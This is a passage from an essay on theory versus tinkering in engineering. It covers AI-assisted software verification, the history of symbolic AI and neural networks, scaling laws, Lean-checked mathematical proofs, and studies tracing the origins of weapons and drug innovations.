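| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | The code does what a detailed specification requires | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | The program exits normally | about 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | A small program using libsignal | Ten theorems about secrecy and authentication | about 6.5 million |

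At the seL4 team's pace, 6.5 million lines would have taken 650 person-years. That exaggerates the saving, because AI systems write much longer proofs than people do, and the length of a proof is a poor measure of what it establishes. Human labour is a better comparison. The Signal paper has nine authors, and if all had worked full-time for the four weeks, they would have spent about 0.7 person-years. But they built on earlier proofs about Signal that people had written without AI, and they used a great deal of computing power. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the project's leaders, thinks that verifying all the world's software this way is still a long way off.

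Signal itself is taking part in a separate attempt, Signal Shot, with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean. According to Lean FRO (2026), the project aims to verify both the protocol and its implementation in the programming language Rust.

### Who checks the specification

Software verification still requires human judgement even when proofs are easy to produce. Alperen Keles, a software-testing researcher, objects that people still have to check the specifications and the models of the machine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that these have become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying experts are still necessary, but the history of verified software supports their claim.

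Writing a specification is harder than it looks. Someone who wants a program to sort a list might require that the output be in increasing order, but a program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, which is easy to forget because no human programmer would need to be told. Anthropic's property has a similar gap, since a program that ignores its input and stops at once exits normally every time. The proofs therefore show that the libraries won't crash at the tested entry points, but not that they give correct answers. Claude did prove something stronger about a piece of the Linux operating system that decompresses data, where it could use a published standard that defines the right answer.

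For most software, nobody has written such a standard. DeMillo and colleagues opened their paper with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches a vague, intuitive one. No proof can do this, because the intuition is not a mathematical statement. People have to read the specification, think about what they want, and try out examples. This gets harder as the goal gets vaguer, which is a serious problem for efforts to prove that an AI system will do no harm, such as the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA.

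Software that does what its designers specified can still kill people. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A program pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the airplane was climbing too steeply, and in both cases the sensor was wrong. The designers had specified that the program should act on a single sensor's reading. A correct proof that the code met this requirement would not have prevented either crash.

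The model of the machine can be wrong too, as it was for CompCert's PowerPC instructions. In January 2018, researchers revealed a more serious gap with the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start executing them. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work still affects how quickly the processor can fetch data afterwards. An attacker can measure these delays to discover passwords and keys. The processors still produced the correct final results, so a proof based only on those results could not have ruled out the attacks.

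DeepMind's proofs about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust. That is three times as long as the whole C program of seL4, but only 0.4 per cent as long as the 6.5-million-line proof. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1 per cent of the code for a closer look, which is much less work than reading the whole proof. But an AI system helped write the specifications and then helped decide what people should re-examine, so the reviewers were not fully independent of the system whose work they were checking.

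Engineers can check a machine model by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip and comparing the results. They can check a specification by trying it on programs they know to be faulty, as DeepMind did with the two old bugs. Both methods are forms of testing and have the limits Dijkstra described. But a specification is usually much shorter than the program and its proof, and engineers can reuse a good machine model for many programs, so each hour of checking covers more code than it did before.

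## Symbolic AI and neural networks

Programmers can prove that a sorting program works because they can state exactly what sorting means, but nobody has managed to state exactly what makes a picture show a cat. AI researchers have tried two approaches to such problems. In symbolic AI, people write down what they know as explicit symbols and rules that others can read. A neural network is a system of adjustable numerical connections that learns its behaviour from examples. Symbolic AI had most of the money and prestige in the 1970s, but neural networks have since overtaken it in vision, speech and language. Both approaches involved theory and tinkering, though people often describe this change as a victory of tinkering over theory.

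### One small task, done both ways

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. The answer should be 1 if exactly one input is 1. A symbolic program needs a single rule:

if x and y differ, answer 1; otherwise answer 0

A unit in a simple neural network multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network of two such units that computes exclusive-or. A "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output gives each input a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5. The output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and the hidden unit a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

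| x | y | Hidden unit (on if x + y > 1.5) | Total at the output unit | Output (on if total > 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

No choice of weights lets a single unit compute exclusive-or. Suppose its weights are w₁ and w₂ and its threshold is t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Since t is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

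Rumelhart and his colleagues chose the weights in the table by hand, but they also let a network learn its own from small random values. After 558 passes through the four examples, its two units were computing these totals:

hidden total = 2.2 − 6.4x − 6.4y

output total = 6.3 − 4.2x − 4.2y − 9.4h

where h is the hidden unit's output. Each unit turned its total into an output with the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−total)) instead of a sharp threshold. The network's answers work out at 0.10 when both inputs are off, 0.88 when one is on and 0.11 when both are on. Its hidden unit switches on when both inputs are off, whereas the one in the table switches on when both are on. It takes some arithmetic to discover this even in a network with seven adjustable numbers, and large language models have hundreds of billions.

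### The perceptron dispute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University became famous in 1958, when the US Office of Naval Research publicised his perceptron. The machine he built had 400 light sensors in a square grid, 512 "association units" and eight output units. The connections from the sensors to the association units were fixed, usually at random. Only the weights between the association units and the outputs could change, and the machine adjusted them whenever it gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt's group had a theorem that this procedure would eventually find a set of weights that did the task, if any existed.

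Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought this theorem established very little, because a machine that tried every possible setting would also find the right one eventually. The useful question was how long learning took. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they found tasks for which learning time grew faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

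Minsky and Papert also proved limits on what a perceptron could compute, whatever its weights. They assumed that each association unit was connected to only a small part of the picture, because otherwise a single unit could do the whole task and the theory would be trivial. One task was parity, or deciding whether the number of black squares is odd. Exclusive-or is parity with only two squares. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every square.

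Another task was to decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. One example has three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is separate. The figure is therefore connected exactly when the links go to different outer bars, which is exclusive-or again.

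If the bars are long enough, no association unit receives input from both ends. Moving the left link then changes the perceptron's total by a, and moving the right link changes it by b, regardless of what happens at the other end. Both a and b must be positive, since either change alone has to push the total over the threshold. Making both changes pushes the total higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

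Minsky and Papert also had positive results. A perceptron can recognise whether a shape is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, even if each association unit is connected to only three points. Each unit only has to check whether a white point lies on the line between two black ones.

All these theorems concern networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert knew that enough hidden units could overcome the limits, but nobody had a good way to train them. Their doubt that anyone would find one rested only on an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

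Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot judge parity or connectedness at a glance either. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block said it was virtually impossible to tell which was which by looking. He complained that Minsky and Papert had treated "a temporary handhold" as if it were the finished structure.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that two of the main American neural network groups had moved on to other work before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. Bernard Widrow was applying his methods successfully to antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its money ran out in 1966, then spent up to two years persuading the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, to fund a robot that used symbolic AI. Olazaran concluded that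 the usual history, in which Minsky and Papert proved neural networks hopeless and everyone gave up, gets the timing wrong and overstates the proof.

Rosenblatt continued his work, but without the large grants he wanted. A former official at the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that its grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach, though few people at the time had the money to develop an alternative.

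Papert (1988) confirmed part of this account in *One AI or Many?*, admitting to "some hostility" towards neural networks and a wish to stop money going into misleading applications of them. He also agreed that the book had demonstrated much less than its readers believed.

In a later article, Olazaran attributes the official history to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funding and authority. His evidence about money and timing is good. But he assumes from the start that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and therefore cannot cause that ending. He could hardly have concluded, then, that the perceptron lost because of its technical faults. Those faults were serious, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped much, given the hardware of the time.

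### How to train a hidden unit

Rumelhart and his colleagues refuted Minsky and Papert's conjecture with a method called back-propagation, which others had discovered independently. A unit with a sharp threshold is hard to train because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on its output. If the output follows a smooth curve instead, every small change has some effect, and calculus gives the size of that effect.

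Suppose the output should be t but is actually o. Define the output unit's error signal as

δ(output) = (t − o) × o(1 − o)

where o(1 − o) is the slope of the smooth curve. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so the method works out its error signal from its effect on the output:

δ(hidden) = h(1 − h) × w × δ(output)

Here h is the hidden unit's output and w is the weight from that unit to the output unit. Each weight then changes by the product of a small constant, the error signal of the unit receiving the connection, and the output of the unit sending it. In a deeper network, the computer repeats the second formula layer by layer, from the output back towards the input.

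The formulas come from the chain rule of calculus. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, remark that researchers took decades to realise how useful this old rule was for neural networks. The formulas give the direction in which the error falls fastest, but following it does not guarantee a good solution, since training can get stuck where every small change increases the error. In hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, Rumelhart and colleagues saw this happen only twice. So although the method came from theory, they became confident that it would work only through experience.

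In *Foreword*, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou (2017) thinks that people who ask whether *Perceptrons* killed a field miss the more interesting question of what Minsky and Papert understood that their opponents did not. He suspects that deep learning may still lack this understanding. It may include their warning that experiments on small networks are worthless if they ignore problems that appear in larger ones. Samuel Langley ran into such problems when he enlarged his model airplanes.

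### Contests with a score

Speech recognition was one of the first areas in which researchers could compare approaches by their scores. From 1971 to 1976, ARPA paid several teams to build systems that understood spoken sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, understood about 95 per cent of its test sentences. It searched a huge network of possible pronunciations and used comparatively little linguistic reasoning. A system from the company BBN used much more elaborate linguistic knowledge and understood 44 per cent, though its task was harder.

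Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM went further and treated speech recognition as a problem in probability. Given a recording A, their system looked for the words W that maximised

P(W) × P(A | W)

The first term is the probability that somebody would say those words, which the group estimated by counting word sequences in large collections of text. The second is the probability that the words would sound like the recording, which the group estimated from recorded speech. Jelinek reportedly joked that recognition improved whenever a linguist left the group. By the 1990s this statistical approach dominated speech recognition. In 2011 a team at Microsoft replaced part of such a system with a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers. This cut the share of words the system got wrong in telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent.

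IBM applied the same idea to translation, using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. In a US government evaluation in 1993, judges found IBM's translations slightly more fluent than those of Systran, a commercial system with hand-written rules (0.58 to 0.54), but Systran's preserved the meaning better (0.74 to 0.67). In a 2005 government test of translation from Arabic, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 and Systran 0.11. The scoring method counted word sequences shared with human translations, which is unfair to rule-based systems because a good translation can use different words. Still, Google stopped using Systran in 2007. It began replacing its statistical system with a neural network in 2016, and reported that this reduced translation errors by about 60 per cent.

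Symbolic AI also had successes. The expert system MYCIN contained several hundred rules that its designers had obtained by interviewing doctors. In 1979 researchers at Stanford University asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which came from the computer. The specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for individual members of Stanford's medical faculty. XCON, which checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, saved the company millions of dollars a year.

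Expert systems did badly outside their narrow subjects. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, thought they lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write common sense down. Two years later he estimated that the project would need about 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, his team had entered tens of millions of rules and facts, and Cyc still did not have the general common sense he had hoped for. Few public tests included Cyc, so outsiders cannot say exactly how close it came.

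The best-known contest was in computer vision. Entrants in the ImageNet competition trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses about each new picture and was marked wrong only if all five were incorrect.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Type of system |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features |
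| 2012 | 15.3% | Neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Neural network |

The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had entered a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, which took about a week to train on two graphics cards designed for video games. The older systems also learned from the photographs, but they used features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in each part of a picture, whereas the Toronto network learned its own. Its designers used some systematic parameter variation and found, for example, that removing any one of the middle layers made the results about two percentage points worse, but they had no theory that predicted the best number of layers.

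### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In March 2019 he published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

Sutton starts from the premise that computing keeps getting much cheaper, which has been broadly true. But the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or five-fold a year since 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown by roughly a third a year. Most of the increase in training computing power therefore came from spending more money.

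Sutton next observes that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed. On that assumption, the obvious way to improve a system is to add what they know about the subject. This works for a while and satisfies the researchers, but Sutton thinks progress then stalls, partly because the added knowledge makes the system too complicated to benefit from faster computers. XCON and Cyc fit this description well.

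Sutton draws his evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess is a weaker example than he suggests. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using about 8,000 features that engineers had built in, and grandmasters had helped to tune it. Go is a better example. DeepMind's AlphaGo had learned partly from human games when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, beat that version by 100 games to none.

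Sutton concludes from these cases that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. He adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build systems that can discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered. This is the most speculative step, because four successes cannot show that every other subject works the same way.

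Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led AI research at MIT, replied within a week with *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, though in different places. People designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks did not have to learn this. People also chose the architecture and labelled the training data. Brooks added that chips were no longer improving as they once had, and that large networks use far more power than the brain's 20 watts.

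Brooks was right about the networks of 2012. But in 2020 researchers at Google tested image networks with much less of this built-in structure. These networks did worse than the older design when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. Sutton would predict this result, although people still had to design the new networks and collect the pictures.

Sutton doubts that large language models are a good example of his lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they use enormous computing power but also absorb much human knowledge, because they learn to imitate what people write. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models. AI companies had already started to combine the two approaches, training language models on human text and then rewarding them for correct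 answers to mathematics and programming problems.

### Alchemy

Ali Rahimi's 2017 talk, which provoked Yann LeCun's list of inventions that came before their theories, was about whether anyone understood why these systems worked. Rahimi granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing software, but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. To show how fragile the methods were, he described an engineer whose network's error rate jumped from under 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent because someone on another team had changed how the software rounded numbers.

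Another of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing shifts in the distribution of those signals. Rahimi complained that everybody repeated this explanation and hardly anybody had tested it. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested it by adding random shifts after the rescaling. Their networks still trained about as well, so the standard explanation was probably wrong.

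LeCun found the comparison with alchemy insulting and dangerous. He replied that the same attitude had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years because the networks lacked theoretical guarantees, despite plenty of evidence that they worked. His own networks read handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s.

Both of them had a case. If engineers had waited for a correct explanation of batch normalisation, they would have lost several years of useful results, much as British theorists fell behind while waiting for a complete theory of lift. But when nobody understands why a method works, it can also stop working inexplicably, as the engineer with the rounding problem discovered.

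### What theory can predict

Deep learning results have contradicted theorists' expectations more than once. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks memorised nearly all of the labels. The usual theory gave no guarantee that networks able to memorise so much would do well on new pictures, yet the same networks did so when trained with correct labels.

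Researchers have had more success in predicting how performance changes with size. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next. A lower loss is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

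where N is the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the model and D is the number of text fragments used to train it. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula can show how best to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text.

| Model | Parameters | Text fragments | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
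| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla did better on most tests, scoring 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60 on a broad examination of knowledge. The exact constants in the team's formula are less trustworthy, because researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data in 2024 and found that the formula fitted them poorly.

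OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Few engineers in any field can extrapolate so far. But the scaling laws behind such predictions are curves fitted to measurements, closer to Durand and Lesley's propeller tables than to Thomson's equation for cables. Theorists have proposed several explanations for the shape of these curves but have not agreed on one.

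Loss is also an average over a huge amount of text, so it does not determine what a model will do in a particular situation. OpenAI's report mentions a reasoning test on which scores had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 did very well.

A few predictions do come from theory. The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each step of training, and the best value usually depends on the size of the network. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out mathematically how to widen a network without changing the best rate. In 2022 they reported tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and tuning took only 7 per cent as much computation as training. This is principled design in the full sense, though the theory doesn't predict what the network will learn.

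### Which side had the theory?

The designers of symbolic systems could read their rules, but they seldom had a theory that predicted how thousands of rules would behave together. Engineers at Digital, for example, changed roughly half of XCON's rules every year as products changed and faults appeared, and much of this iterative design was empirical tinkering.

MYCIN's designers also needed a way to handle uncertain evidence. They gave each conclusion a "certainty factor", and if two rules supported the same diagnosis with factors a and b, the program combined them as

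a + b(1 − a)

so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 became 0.8. This looks reasonable, but it overstates the case when both rules rely on the same underlying evidence. The designers kept it because it was simple and MYCIN gave good advice.

Neural network research drew on Rosenblatt's theorem in the 1960s and the chain rule in the 1980s, and Jelinek's group derived its speech recogniser from probability theory. The methods that won lacked the readable account of their subject that symbolic systems offered. A linguist could look at a rule in Systran and say what it was for, but nobody wrote the corresponding rule in Google's network, and it may not exist in any form a linguist would recognise.

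### Proofs from networks, checked by rules

Symbolic AI began with mathematics. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Such programs struggled with longer proofs because there were too many possible steps to try. Neural networks can learn which steps look promising, but they make mistakes. Recent systems therefore use a network to propose a proof and a proof assistant such as Lean to check it, as in the AI-written proofs about software. During training, the result of the check can serve as the reward, so the network learns from its own attempts and needs fewer examples from people.

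In July 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with every proof checked in Lean. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five, but they wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people had to grade them.

In January 2026, AI systems solved problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another, from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found an argument, and another AI system, Aristotle, turned it into a proof verified in Lean. Within the year, AI systems were settling far more famous problems.

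People had to decide what problem 728 meant before anyone could solve it, because the original wording allowed trivial answers. A similar difficulty had already caused confusion in November 2025, when Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 in about six hours. The problem asks whether, for certain sets of bases, every large enough number is a sum of numbers that each use only the digits 0 and 1 in a different base. Mathematicians soon noticed that the formal version let the sums include the number 1, which a 1996 paper on the question had excluded. Lean had correctly checked the proof of an easier problem, and the harder one was still open.

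## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases by who had a working device first, whose device performed better, whose failed less in use, and who could predict what would happen in untried conditions. "Theory" means principled design, and "measurement" means systematic parameter variation. Several entries are close judgments.

| Case | First working device | Better performance | Fewer failures in use | Prediction in untried conditions |
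|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Tinkering, with an idea from physics about air pressure | Tinkering and measurement, joined by theory after about 1850 | Better workmanship and simple tests | Theory for efficiency, nobody for boiler explosions |
| Atlantic cable | A mixture, which lasted a few weeks | Theory | Neither in 1858, testing by 1866 | Theory for signals, nobody for insulation |
| Aircraft | Measurement, with calculated propellers | Measurement at first, theory for jets | Tinkering, through repeated flights | Theory, with some bad misses |
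| Suspension bridges | Tinkering | Theory, which allowed longer and cheaper spans | Rules drawn from wrecks, later measurement | Nobody, until wind tunnel tests |
| Nuclear energy | Theory | Theory, with no rival | Theory and measurement together | Theory for the first reactor, but not for Castle Bravo |
| Software | Tinkering | Tinkering, which produced far larger programs | Proof, for the few programs that had one | Proof, where its assumptions held |
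| AI | A mixture on both sides | Neural networks, by a mixture | No fair comparison | Fitted curves for average loss, nobody for particular behaviour |

Theory clearly came first only in nuclear energy. But theory, if it includes proof, gave the best predictions about untried conditions in five of the seven cases, though these predictions usually covered only part of what mattered.

Nuclear energy is probably the exception because a half-finished reactor is useless. A bad steam engine still pumps some water, so its owner has a reason to keep and improve it. A pile of graphite and uranium below the critical size does nothing anyone would pay for, and without a theory nobody would have kept adding to it. The turbojet had the same difficulty, since a gas turbine with poor blades cannot keep itself running.

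### When tinkering wins

Five conditions might explain when tinkering works better than principled design: failures do little harm, feedback is fast, faults are visible, small trials predict the results of large ones, and the existing theory leaves out something important. Each condition fits some of the cases well and others poorly.

The Wright brothers and steamboat builders both relied on tinkering, and both lost little when a design failed. The Wrights could usually mend a damaged glider and fly it again. Exploding steamboat boilers killed thousands of people, but passengers and crews suffered most of the harm. Small losses for the builder may better explain why people choose to tinker than whether the result is good.

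Programmers can often test a change within minutes, which helped them make software reliable without proofs. At Tacoma, the deck showed signs of trouble even before it was finished, but the bridge fell before anyone had installed a working remedy. Feedback has to come early enough to leave time to find a remedy and apply it.

Visible faults helped tinkering succeed in image recognition, where every test picture came with the right answer. It is harder to explain tinkering's success in software this way, because many bugs stayed hidden for years. Rare bugs usually do little harm, unless an attacker is looking for them or a single failure would be a disaster.

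Small trials predicted large ones fairly well for propellers, whose models came within about 10 per cent of the full-sized versions. Fermi's small piles also predicted the full-sized reactor well, but only with the help of a theory, so small trials did not favour tinkering in that case.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest case of a theory that left out something important, and its designers would have done better to follow Roebling's old rules. But empirical work did not make up for incomplete theory in the case of the Atlantic cable. Thomson's equation left out the failure of insulation, and Whitehouse's experiments did not reveal the danger either. Tinkerers also miss a mechanism that the theory omits, unless their trials happen to include it.

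Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. How closely the trials resembled real use seems to be the best candidate. Whitehouse's experiments were cheap and quick and gave clear results, but they misled him because his circuits were too unlike an Atlantic cable. Langley's small airplanes and the successful flights of Ariane 4 misled engineers in the same way.

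### Inventing a device, making it safe and extending it

Theory helps most when engineers extend a device to a new size, speed or purpose, because they have to know which of its features will still work there, whereas an inventor needs only one version that works. Prandtl's formula let a designer compare two wingspans on paper, and Carnot's let an engineer compare steam temperatures that no boiler had yet reached. An incomplete theory is also most dangerous when engineers extend a device, because it gives them the confidence to leave familiar conditions.

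The cases are more mixed on safety. Inspectors found weak boilers by pumping cold water into them, without knowing why boilers exploded. Regulators likewise require trials on people before they approve a new drug, even if its designers can explain exactly how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the British pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971.

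But people who inherit a safety rule without the reason for it tend to break it. The operators at Chernobyl ran the reactor with fewer control rods inserted than the required minimum, and bridge designers stopped using deep trusses. Both rules were sound, and people might have kept following them if they had better understood their purpose. Theory may therefore matter more for keeping a device safe as people change it than for making it safe the first time.

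### Weapons and basic science

Studies that counted hundreds of smaller advances are a useful comparison, because famous cases may be unusual. The US Defense Department began one in the 1960s, after spending about $10 billion on research in science and technology since the Second World War. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They compared each system with its predecessor, looked for science or technology that the predecessor had not used, and traced it back to the people who had the idea and first showed that it could work. The teams documented 710 of these steps, which they called events, and thought a longer search would have found two to three times as many.

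Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, published early results in 1966 and 1967. They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from research with no practical aim.

Much of the knowledge also came late. For the Lance missile, 41 per cent of the events happened after engineering development had begun, and for the Minuteman II missile 60 per cent did. The Defense Department had started developing Lance after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. Isenson thought such assurances were wrong because designers extrapolated from experience and had to extrapolate further for more advanced systems.

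Scientists attacked the study. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item in Physics Today, reported that federal officials doubted the study had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general, but were considering a similar one of their own. The result was the National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used for memory in early computers), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). It classed about 70 per cent of the key events as "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, about 20 per cent as research with a practical mission, and about 10 per cent as development.

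The usual explanation for the contradiction is that Project Hindsight covered only the period since 1945, whereas TRACES went back to the 1850s. In Hindsight's own data, basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so a cut-off of about 20 years was bound to miss a lot of it.

The TRACES figures give an estimate of how much difference the cut-off made. In TRACES, 70 per cent of nonmission events and 38 per cent of mission-oriented ones happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Out of every 100 events, a 20-year limit would therefore leave 21 of the 70 nonmission events, about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones and at most all 10 from development. The nonmission share would fall from 70 per cent to roughly half, which is still far above 0.3 per cent.

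Most of the disagreement must therefore come from other choices. Project Hindsight compared a missile with an earlier missile, which left out all the science that both depend on, such as Newton's laws. TRACES studied new kinds of device and stopped at the first working version, so it left out the later improvements that Project Hindsight was designed to find. The two studies also sorted events differently, and each sponsor had an interest in the answer it got. The Defense Department wanted research that produced weapons, and the National Science Foundation pays for basic science.

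Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, repeated the Hindsight exercise for a tank, a helicopter and two missiles. Most of their 134 events again came late, in applied research and engineering. They warned against concluding that basic research was unimportant, because they had counted only improvements over the previous system. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory and found important events along the way. Isenson had similarly conceded that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids would hardly have invented the transistor.

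The studies on both sides compare motives for doing research more than methods of design, which are the subject of the seven cases. A researcher with no practical aim may try things in a laboratory to see what happens, while a weapons engineer with a definite aim may calculate everything in advance. The studies also start from successes and trace backwards, so they can't show how often either kind of research pays off. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, explains that this approach is popular because the data are easier to get and because sponsors have little interest in research that may have led to nothing.

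### Two counts of new drugs

Drug discovery allows a closer comparison of design methods. In target-based discovery, researchers start from a theory that a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, is involved in a disease, then look for a drug that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they give compounds to cells or animals and watch for a useful change, without assuming how the compounds work.

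In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony traced the origins of the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1999 to 2008. They paid special attention to first-in-class drugs, which work in a way no earlier drug did. In 2014 Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann did the same for first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013. The table separates small molecules, such as aspirin, from biologics, which are mostly antibodies and other proteins. A few drugs fit none of the columns.

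| Drugs counted | Small molecules found without a target | Small molecules found from a target | Biologics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-class, 1999–2008 (Swinney and Anthony) | 28 | 17 | 25 |
| Followers, 1999–2008 (Swinney and Anthony) | 30 | 83 | 31 |
| First-in-class, 1999–2013 (Eder and colleagues) | 33 | 45 | 33 |

Swinney and Anthony concluded that phenotypic screening had produced more first-in-class small molecules than target-based approaches, even though the industry had concentrated on target-based work. They suggested that this focus might partly explain why drug research had become less productive. Eder's team counted biologics as target-based, and so attributed 78 drugs to target-based approaches and 33 to all others.

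Definitions explain some of the difference. Eder's team reserved the term "phenotypic screening" for testing large numbers of compounds without a target in mind, and counted only eight drugs discovered that way. Researchers found the other 25 by starting with a compound whose effects they partly knew. But target-based discovery also leads among small molecules alone, by 45 to 33, so definitions and biologics cannot fully explain the difference.

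The extra five years probably matter more. Target-based methods became practical in about 1985, and drugs discovered that way took a median of 20 years from the first published idea to approval. The first large group would so have arrived in about 2005, near the end of Swinney and Anthony's period. Subtracting their count from the later one suggests that target-based methods produced roughly 28 new small molecules in 2009–2013 and other methods only five. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams may have classified some older drugs differently.

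Eder and his colleagues all worked for the drug company Novartis, so their count may reflect how the industry likes to see its own methods. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* compares the two counts and still concludes that the industry should work more on methods that do not start from a target. Both teams counted approved drugs but not failed projects, so neither could show which method gives a project the better chance of success.

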